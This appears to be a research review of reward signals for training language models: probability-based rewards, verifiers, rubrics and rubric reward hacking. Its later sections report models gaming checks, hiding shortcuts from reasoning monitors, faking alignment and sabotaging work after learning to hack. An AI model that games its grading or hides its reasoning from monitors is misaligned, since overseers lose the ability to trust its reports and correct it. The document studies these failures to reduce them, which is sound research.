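If a question has only one correct answer string, VeriFree's reward equals exact match on average. Suppose the policy would write the reference answer 80 percent of the time after some reasoning. Exact match would give that reasoning 1 point four times out of five and 0 otherwise, whereas VeriFree always gives it 0.8. The updates are less noisy because the reward doesn't depend on which final answer the policy happens to sample. The update also trains the policy to write the reference answer, in proportion to the same probability, so reasoning that ends in "a total of 7 apples" when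 the answer is 6 has little influence.

One token can greatly change a product of probabilities. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR uses the mean, subtracts the mean that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Reasoning therefore gets little reward when the answer was easy to guess from the question.

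Both methods score the reasoning and ignore the final answer that the policy would have written. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the written answer instead. The policy produces several pieces of reasoning s₁, s₂, and so on, usually 16. For each, the program computes the probability of the written answer a and of the reference answer a\*. The reward is

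reward(a) = Σ P(a | sⱼ) × P(a\* | sⱼ) / Σ P(a | sⱼ)

This is a weighted average of the reference answer's probability, with more weight on reasoning that is more likely to produce the answer *a*. An answer scores well if the reasoning that leads to it also tends to lead to the reference answer.

### "3 hours" and "180 minutes"

Suppose a question asks how long a train journey takes, and the reference answer is "3 hours". The policy writes three responses. One works in hours and ends in "3 hours", one works in minutes and ends in "180 minutes", and one makes a mistake and ends in "2 hours". Suppose also that the policy assigns these probabilities to each answer after each piece of reasoning:

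| Reasoning | "3 hours" | "180 minutes" | "2 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In hours | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| In minutes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| Mistaken | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the reference answer is "3 hours", a rule that compares strings accepts only that exact text and rejects "180 minutes". A rule that extracts and compares numbers also rejects it, because 3 is not 180. A developer could add a conversion for time, but joules, torr and dollars would each need their own.

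General-Verifier can convert the units and accept both correct answers. If the length penalty counts characters, "180 minutes" earns 0.8 because it is four characters longer than "3 hours".

VeriFree's rewards are the probabilities of "3 hours", which are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If "hours" is certain once the policy has written "3", RLPR's two token probabilities average 0.9 for the reasoning in hours, 0.6 for the reasoning in minutes and 0.5 for the mistaken reasoning. If "3" has a probability of 0.1 without any reasoning, RLPR subtracts 0.55, which leaves 0.35, 0.05 and 0.

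For "180 minutes", the conditional expectation reward is (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) / (0.1 + 0.7), or about 0.28. The same formula gives 0.68 for "3 hours" and 0.05 for "2 hours".

| Reward | Response ending in "3 hours" | Response ending in "180 minutes" | Response ending in "2 hours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| General-Verifier, if its verdicts are right | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| VeriFree | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
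| RLPR | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Only the judge gives "180 minutes" a reward above the average for the three responses. The probability-based rewards score it above the wrong answer but below the average, so training on this group would make the model less likely to produce it. In a group with more wrong answers, it would score above the average and training would reinforce it. These rewards therefore reduce the string rule's false negative but don't eliminate it. Zhou and colleagues found that giving VeriFree several equivalent reference answers for each mathematics problem improved results slightly.

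The conditional expectation reward can also give credit to wrong answers. In a counting problem described by Xiao and colleagues, the correct answer, 14, earned 0.752, while 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned 0.00004. They attribute the credit for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't measure numerical distance. 13 scores high because the reasoning that leads to it also gives the model a fair chance of answering 14. For a counting problem, 13 is wrong, yet training would reinforce it if a group of answers contained only 13s and 94s.

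### How much these rewards improve training

Each team found its own method best. With an 8-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues report 67.2 percent on MMLU-Pro for their method, VeriFree, and 65.9 for General-Verifier. Xiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general questions and found VeriFree the weakest of five rewards. Over six benchmarks, VeriFree averaged 44.9, exact match 46.5, a rule-based checker 47.6, General-Verifier 47.7 and their own reward 48.7. In RLPR's comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, the averages were 53.6 for RLPR, 52.6 for rules, 52.0 for General-Reasoner and 49.4 for VeriFree.

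The best general method in these comparisons beat hand-written rules by about one point. When Xiao and colleagues trained on mathematics problems, the rules did as well as their probability-based reward or slightly better. Averaging the two scores gave the best result in all four of their settings, so the rules still contributed something the policy's probabilities did not.

Most of the benchmarks are mathematical or multiple-choice, so they are easy to grade. They show whether the policy reasons better, but they provide less evidence of how well each method rewards the free-form answers it was designed for.

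### Numbers and mathematical objects

The choice of checker can matter much more when answers are complicated. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two data sets with three verifiers. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, mostly with short numerical answers. The Principia Collection has 248,748 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or functions defined in pieces. Before training, the model averaged 13.31 across the benchmarks. Afterward, the averages were:

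| Verifier | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-Verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The three verifiers presumably gave similar rewards on most DeepScaleR problems, because there are fewer ways to write a number than a formula. Rule-based checking rejected −4in when the reference answer was −4ni, because the symbols were in a different order and the i was typeset differently. It also rejected an infinite product that used m as its index instead of n. When a verifier rejects most correct answers, many groups receive only zero rewards, which probably explains why training with math-verify on Principia raised the average by only 3 points.

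General-Verifier did worse for a different reason. Aggarwal and colleagues had people judge 168 pairs of answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. General-Verifier recognized 93 percent of the equivalent pairs, so low recall doesn't explain its result. But its reported precision implies that it accepted about 14 of the 93 pairs that were not equivalent, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 2. These pairs are unusually difficult, so the figures aren't general error rates, but they suggest that a policy could learn to produce wrong answers that General-Verifier accepts. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5 percent to 0.42 percent, which looks more like a collapse than slow learning.

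Models trained to check answers were not always more accurate than general-purpose ones. The largest version of CompassVerifier, a later model trained for this task, has 32 billion parameters and agreed with the human labels on 91.7 percent of the pairs. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller general-purpose model that was given only instructions, agreed on 92.3 percent.

GPT-OSS-120B may have had an advantage as the judge on Principia because it had also written the problems and the reference answers. It wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the team used an answer as the reference only if at least five solutions agreed on it, which GPT-OSS-120B also checked. The judge was therefore comparing responses with answers in its own notation. But the policy trained with this judge also did well on benchmarks from other sources, so it had learned more than the kinds of answers the judge tended to accept.

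### Combining a rule with a reward model

Rules for mathematics rarely accept a wrong answer, whereas learned reward models can distinguish between responses that a rule scores the same. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method called HERO. A rule first accepts or rejects each response to a prompt, and HERO then rescales the reward model's scores within each group. If scores can vary by 0.05 in either direction, rejected responses get between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can never lift a rejected response above an accepted one.

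Suppose the rule rejects all four responses in a group and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 5. The policy would learn nothing from the rule alone. HERO's rewards are −0.05, −0.025, 0 and 0.05, so the response with the highest score gets a positive advantage. GRPO's standardization enlarges these small differences, and the reward model alone determines what the policy learns from this group.

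Tao and colleagues tested the idea on a 4-billion-parameter model, using two sets of mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check. After training on 2,000 easily checked problems, the model averaged 66.3 percent with HERO, 57.1 with the rule alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. When the training problems were also hard to check, the averages fell to 56.5, 54.2 and 53.7. The rule accepted few responses to those problems, so HERO had little reliable information about correctness. HERO makes better use of a good rule, but developers in other subjects would still need to find a rule that works there.

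### One framework with several checkers

Another approach is to send each type of task to its own checker. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), by Tencent's Yuanbao team, describes "a unified verification framework" that does this. It uses exact match for answers with a single correct form. When an answer in mathematics, logic or science can take several forms, a model trained for that subject judges whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. The framework runs programs against tests. For search tasks, a reward model trained on pairs of responses scores the answers.

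The system uses several criteria under one name. A search response can score well without agreeing with any reference answer, while a program passes if it produces the right outputs. The developers could replace the tests for code without changing how the system scores chemistry. Every checker returns a number, which is all that GRPO needs. People still have to write each checker and send each task to the right one.

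General-Verifier comes closer to a single criterion, since one model applies the same question to every subject. But whether 26.32 matches 26.3 still depends on the task, and the model decides based on what it learned from Gemini's verdicts. Unlike a program, it has no written rounding tolerance that a developer can look up.

The Yuanbao team also found that training a smaller model only on search made it worse at mathematics, science and logic, so a reward can affect tasks it does not score.

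### Crossing prompts with rewards

Comparisons between answer checkers and learned reward models usually change the training prompts as well, so it is hard to tell which change caused a difference in results. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, taken from mathematics problems, General-Reasoner's web questions or ordinary chat requests. A rule checked the mathematics answers, and General-Verifier checked the answers to the web questions. The reward model scored whole responses without a reference answer.

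| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

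There is no run with chat prompts and a verifier, because those prompts have no reference answers.

Training on chat improved mathematics scores about as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised both chat scores considerably, but they remained far below those of the model trained on chat. Training on more questions with reference answers didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner's own 4-billion-parameter model had trained on 46 times as many prompts and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

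The verifier and the reward model may teach different things despite the similar mathematics scores. Random rewards have also raised the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, so part of the gain may come from skills that almost any reinforcement learning brings out. Yin and colleagues found that reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6 percent of responses to about 20 percent in both the chat run and the mathematics run with a verifier, so the gain isn't just better formatting. On the harder AIME problems, the verifier run scored slightly higher than the chat run, at 14.3 percent compared with 11.7 percent.

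Language models scored the chat benchmarks, and they may favor the same stylistic features as the reward model. A second judge gave much lower scores on AlpacaEval 2 but still rated the chat-trained model higher, at 21.9 compared with 8.9 for the model trained on mathematics with a verifier. The chat-trained model also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for length and formatting.

A training run can also combine the two kinds of reward. In one run, half the prompts were mathematics problems scored by the rule and half were chat requests scored by the reward model. The model reached 81.0 on MATH-500 and 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2. When the reward model scored both halves, the results were 78.6 and 54.0. Using the rule for mathematics therefore lowered the chat score, even though the rule never scored a chat response.

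### Fooled judges and missing reference answers

A policy can sometimes get a judge to accept an empty response, or one so generic that it would fit any question, and such a response could earn the reward on every prompt. The fine-tuned verifier that Huang and colleagues trained against had this weakness. A developer can reject empty answers before they reach the judge, but can filter out other meaningless text only by anticipating each kind.

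VeriFree and RLPR avoid this problem because neither uses an outside model to check the policy's final answer. But they compute the score from the policy itself, so the scoring changes as the policy trains. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the probability of the reference answer and accuracy on MMLU-Pro over the course of training. Both rose during that time, so they would probably correlate strongly even if the probability were a poor guide to which of two responses is better.

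All of these checkers except the reward models also need a reference answer, and a short one works best. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. If the policy gives each token in the answer a probability of 0.9, the product of those probabilities is about 0.53 for six tokens but less than 0.00003 for a hundred. RLPR uses the mean instead, which would stay at 0.9, but for a long text it would mostly measure how predictable the ordinary words are.

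A reference answer wouldn't solve this for open-ended requests. Two good letters of condolence may have hardly a sentence in common, so a letter can differ from the reference and be just as good. To score it, a judge needs a rubric that describes what makes such a letter good.

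## Trials of criteria written separately for each prompt

A rubric for a condolence letter might include criteria such as naming the person who died and offering specific help. These criteria would be useless for grading an answer about drug doses. Developers who train with rubrics therefore write new criteria specific to each prompt, but use the same procedure each time to turn them into a reward.

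### From a rubric to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompt-specific criteria on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a language model read the question and a reference answer, then wrote a rubric with an average of 7.5 criteria. The model labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid.

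During training, GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge. In the explicit version of the method, it decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program computes

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

The team set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. If a rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches the reference, the formula gives the same reward as ordinary RLVR. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10, so it also decides how much each criterion counts.

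One medical prompt describes a man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total need of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units, but recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose response A shows this calculation and recommends 150 units without explaining why. Response B discusses the test results, urges caution and warns about correcting too fast, but recommends all 780 units. With the criteria shortened, the explicit version scores them as follows:

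| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 units (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose (important) | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Says that the test results indicate severe acidity (optional) | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
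| Uses the patient's weight and test results (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risk (pitfall) | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 3.6 / 5.3 ≈ 0.68 | 2.9 / 5.3 ≈ 0.55 |

Response A scores higher, but B still gets more than half the maximum score even though it recommends five times the reference dose. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid. A weighted sum doesn't enforce this rule, though the judge could in the implicit version.

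In the table, a response meets the pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake, which is how Gunjal and colleagues say they treat pitfalls. But the rubric they print begins this item with "Does not mention the risks", so a judge who took those words literally would credit a response for leaving out the warning.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with different rewards. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the implicit version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that rated responses without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7 percent.

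The team also tried using the same four criteria for every prompt: whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful. This general rubric did worse than the specific ones, as expected from the specificity problem. However, the specific rubrics also contained information from the reference answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specificity.

Another experiment used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, which helps to separate the two effects:

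| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. HealthBench itself uses rubrics for grading, which may favor models trained with rubrics, but that can't explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond.

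The exact weights mattered little. In one test, full rubrics gave a score of 37.2. Removing the labels raised it to 38.8, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. Rubrics helped most with the weakest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, raising the trained policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7.

### Other sources of criteria

An instruction checklist takes its criteria from the user's request. For "Write a short picnic invitation that says what happens if it rains," the criteria are at least that the text is an invitation, is short, and covers rain. According to Gunjal and colleagues, earlier work mostly used checklists to grade responses or prepare preference data, rather than as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

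Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, extract criteria that a program can check from reference texts. A language model lists the key points of a good answer and picks out keywords for each from the reference. The score for a key point is

longest sequence of keywords shared in the same order / length of the longer keyword list

Suppose the keywords for a condolence letter are "loss", "Anna", "kindness" and "garden", and the policy's letter contains "Anna", "loss" and "kindness", in that order. The longest shared sequence has two words, such as "loss" and "kindness", so the score is 2/4. An equally good letter that recalls Anna's music instead of her garden would lose credit. Using three reference texts and taking the best match for each key point reduces this problem. The language model also writes small Python programs that check style, including length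 and formatting. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the keyword reward averaged 31.1 across five tests of chat and instruction following, compared with 28.8 with a learned reward model and 28.3 with GPT-4o-mini judging a checklist. The keyword method also needs no judge during training. But the model trained with it scored only slightly higher than one trained to imitate ten times as many reference responses, which averaged 30.5.

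*AutoRule* extracts one set of rules from a whole collection of preferences and applies it to every prompt. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explains why the preferred response in each of 256 pairs is better, turns its reasoning into rules, and merges duplicates. A smaller model then judges what fraction of the rules a response satisfies, and training adds the rescaled fraction to a learned reward. The rules depend on the data. Those from one collection emphasized conciseness, while those from another required step-by-step explanations and complete code.

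The resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.6 percent against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.8 percent for the best baseline. But the developers had also told the judge to accept only concise responses. Without that instruction, the win rate was 16.5 percent, so much of the gain depended on a rule written by hand.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads a written principle and ranks a group of responses by it. After training on 150 principles, the model was tested on 50 new principles and ordered 81.9 percent of response pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5 percent. A developer could give it one principle for contract summaries and another for news alerts without retraining it.

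The wording of the principle made a large difference. Yu and colleagues tested the model on pairs of responses, one detailed but wrong and the other brief but correct. The model chose correctly 82.5 percent of the time when the principle said to consider only accuracy. A principle that asked for accuracy and detail without ranking them could work worse than the vague "Good responses are preferred," so the developer still has to decide which quality matters more.

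Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, leave the choice of reward function to an agent. For each prompt, GPT-5 selects a function from a library or adds a new one if nothing suitable exists. It can write a checking program or download a reward model from the sharing site Hugging Face. The training prompts covered mathematics, code, translation and chat:

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B average | Qwen3-8B average |
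|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| One hand-designed reward per type of task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 as the only judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| Reward chosen by the agent | 41.7 | 47.2 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the agent's lead over the hand-designed rewards to extra test cases and stricter format checks. On this account, the agent did better because its rules were more thorough, not more general. The agent chooses reward models by reading their documentation, so outdated or false claims there could mislead it.

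These methods differ in who makes the decisions that the author of a hand-written rule would normally make:

| Method | The criteria apply to | Who or what chooses them | What applies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues | One prompt | A language model, guided by a reference answer | A judge |
| Instruction checklists | One prompt | The user, and whoever divides the request into items | A judge or program |
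| Keywords and style checks, Jiang and colleagues | One prompt | A language model, using reference texts | Programs |
| Extracted rules, *AutoRule* | A whole data set | Whoever labeled the preferences, and the model that explains them | A judge |
| Stated principles, Yu and colleagues | Any tasks the developer selects | The developer | A reward model |
| Chosen functions, Feng and colleagues | One prompt | An agent | A program or reward model |

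### Misapplied criteria and badly chosen criteria

A judging error occurs when the judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. A specification error occurs when the criteria reward the wrong things, even if the judge applies them perfectly. In the bicarbonate example, response B shows the calculation but never gives the lower dose that the same criterion requires. A judge who overlooked this would make a judging error, adding 0.7 to B's total and raising its reward to 0.68, the same as A's. Even with a perfect judge, B earns 0.55 because of a specification error.

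In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the trained model's responses by the same rubrics. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, the team counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

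| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An audit on a fixed sample would have given little warning of this. On responses from the model before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and wrongly credited only 10.3 percent. Such an audit can't include new credits, which show what the policy is currently learning to get rewarded for. The errors hurt performance on HealthBench. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7, and nothing in the judge's own reward indicated when to stop training. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score ended at 31.6 percent.

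The most common error, a third of all cases, was marking a multi-part criterion as met when the response satisfied only some of its parts. Judges also gave credit for claims that the response only implied, and for responses that were only on the right topic. GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

To look for specification errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model before and after medical training with GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. The ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

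| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics gave 90.2 percent of their weight to things a response should contain, such as particular facts or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 percent to avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that belong in an answer is easier than anticipating every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They met more of the criteria about what to include, but also made more false claims.

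The 78.4 percent figure should be read with some caution. The judges had no rubric for the individual prompt, but they had general instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions made them more likely to penalize what the rubrics had encouraged. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training setup only once, and describe the link between the rubrics' contents and the decline in quality as a correlation.

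On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but this can't explain the smaller drop, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't see them. The trained model's shorter responses to HealthBench prompts may partly explain it.

A better judge helped with both measures. It cut the decline in overall quality by roughly half in medicine and by more in science. But it can't penalize a fault the rubric leaves out.

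### Detecting and reducing rubric hacking

Checking every response with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a test that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less likely the policy is to produce those responses when the rubric is removed. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

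In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge. This lets them identify when hacking begins and study how easily a policy discovers and exploits each bias. In ordinary training, several biases can act at once, which makes their effects hard to separate.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead changes the reward by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy can't keep optimizing the same rubric. This may make any one criterion harder to exploit, but it can't add a missing one, and a random part of a rubric that mostly rewards inclusion will usually do the same. *RubricArmor* (2026) makes a similar objection to remedies applied during training and proposes repairing the rubrics beforehand.

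### Coverage and the work of writing rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers, and that they also help where such answers exist because they can assess the reasoning as well as the result. The gains in medicine and science support the first claim, since one procedure provided useful rewards for very different questions. But the procedure is general only because whoever writes each rubric makes the task-specific decisions.

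Those decisions can be poor. One of Gunjal and colleagues' science prompts is about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. The reference answer is only that it dissolves better in ethanol. The language model nevertheless wrote seven criteria, most of which go beyond that answer. One, labeled important, requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" work. The word is probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", so a response that correctly pointed out that there is no such thing as an "immulcifier" could lose credit.

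A person could fix this rubric in a minute, but the medical data set alone contains 154,808 criteria, and checking them at a minute each would take about 2,600 hours. OpenAI's safety rules used 21 propositions, few enough for the team to test each one by hand.

One advantage of separate rubrics over a shared rule is that a mistake in one rubric directly affects only one prompt. The multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen suggests that such isolated mistakes, like the one about "immulcifiers", are less likely to spread during training than shared ones. But a language model that writes thousands of rubrics can repeat the same bias in most of them, such as rewarding what a response includes much more than what it avoids. The policy can then exploit that bias on almost any prompt, as it could with a flaw in a shared rule.

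Rubrics therefore solve much of the coverage problem, but the problem of specifying what to reward now arises in writing them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubrics as the policy changes, but leave testing these remedies to future work.

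## What developers and evaluators have observed in large models

Most policies in the controlled experiments were small, and researchers had often planted the flaws. AI companies train much larger models on many rewards at once, so their observations come closer to showing how well hand-written checks work in practice. But the companies decide what to publish and usually keep the reward code and training responses private, so outsiders can't count the hacks themselves. The companies also seldom have a second run that differs only in the reward, which makes the reward's effect hard to isolate.

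### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it cheated. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and not part of any production model.

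Over the course of training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, while terms related to hacking became 61 percent less common. At the start, the model took 11.2 percent of its shortcuts without mentioning them. By the end, it took 36.4 percent of them silently. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26 percent as the features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

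| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, silent hacks quadrupled and open ones fell by only a tenth. Someone counting hacking terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown.

Ordinary training on the penalized reward is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose two of four responses pass a test by the same shortcut, but only one mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, and the other two fail without using it. The penalty cancels the reward for the response that mentions the shortcut, so only the one that doesn't mention it earns a reward. GRPO makes that response more likely and the other three less likely, and the policy learns to stop mentioning the shortcut.

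At the start, the reasoning revealed 88.8 percent of the hacks, so it was a good indicator of cheating. Once the penalty made the reward depend on the reasoning, the policy could score higher by changing only its reasoning, which by the end revealed 63.6 percent of the hacks. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the frequency of hacking terms stayed about the same throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the reasoning to reveal a smaller share of the hacks, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in hacking, since training on any flawed check could produce that rise.

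Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's safety reward did score the reasoning. Dragan and Popa also report that, in rare cases, Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading during training.

### Cheating that spreads to other behavior

A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also start to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in November 2025. They first gave a model information about reward hacks, in one version by training it on synthetic documents that described them. They then ran reinforcement learning with some of the coding tasks and checks from Anthropic's real training, where such hacks earned the reward.

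The model learned to hack, and it also did worse on evaluations that had little to do with passing tests. It faked agreement with its training goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged work. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because nobody had rewarded these behaviors directly.

Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, adding safety training on a wide variety of situations, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting changes only the prompt, which tells the model during training that exploiting the check is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacks, but it mostly doesn't develop the wider misbehavior. A common explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disregard what people want only when the cheating goes against its instructions. If so, the damage from a false positive depends on the prompt as well as the checker, and two developers with the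 same flawed rule could end up with quite different models.

Outsiders can't rerun the original experiment because the environments belong to Anthropic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes what its authors believe is the first reproduction with openly available models, environments and software. The models, which had up to 120 billion parameters and trained on programming-contest problems, consistently learned to hack. Some evaluations then showed severe misalignment, but the rates were not high or consistent across all of them. The evidence that large models learn to exploit weak code checks is therefore stronger than the evidence that this makes them broadly harmful.

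The reproduction also found something the original had not described. When the team penalized the model for drifting from its starting version, the model learned to hack but wrote reasoning in which it appeared to solve the problem properly, even though nobody had penalized it for mentioning hacks. This is probably because the starting model rarely wrote about cheating, so such passages counted as drift and lowered the reward more than ordinary-looking reasoning did. Models trained with the penalty were misaligned less often, but a developer who watched only their reasoning would have had less warning of hacking.

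### Confining what a detected hack teaches

One way to discourage hacking is to have a monitor read each response and subtract points for any hack it finds. But undetected hacks then score higher than detected ones, so the policy can learn to evade the monitor. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, published on Anthropic's research blog. They did the work in the MATS research program, and only one of the seven is at Anthropic.

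The GRAFT method adds two adapters (small sets of extra parameters) to the model. Responses that the monitor flags keep their reward but update only the first adapter, while all other responses update both. After training, the developer deletes the first adapter, along with whatever it learned from the flagged hacks.

Undetected hacks may not survive, even though they also update the adapter that the developer keeps. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the accompanying paper, gives two reasons. One is that an undetected hack has a smaller advantage when detected hacks earn rewards too. Under GRPO, if one undetected hack passes and three honest attempts fail, the hack gets an advantage of 1.73. If detected hacks that also earn the reward replace two of the failures, the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the undetected hack's advantage falls to 0.58.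 With penalties instead, the detected hacks would earn nothing and the undetected one would still get at least 1.73.

The other reason is that what the first adapter learns from detected hacks may also make undetected ones likely. The combined model then already assigns undetected hacks a high probability, which leaves less for the second adapter to learn. This fails if the two kinds of hack have little in common, so a monitor that catches only one unusual shortcut would give little protection against the rest.

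Hu and colleagues found that deleting the adapter could prevent hacks, including ones the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They used small models and simple monitors, so the method is still only a proposal for large-scale training. Production systems would more plausibly use language models as monitors, and the researchers note that these may interact differently with the method. A developer could also use some monitors for penalties and others to decide which adapter to update.

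### Repairing the checker for Gaia2

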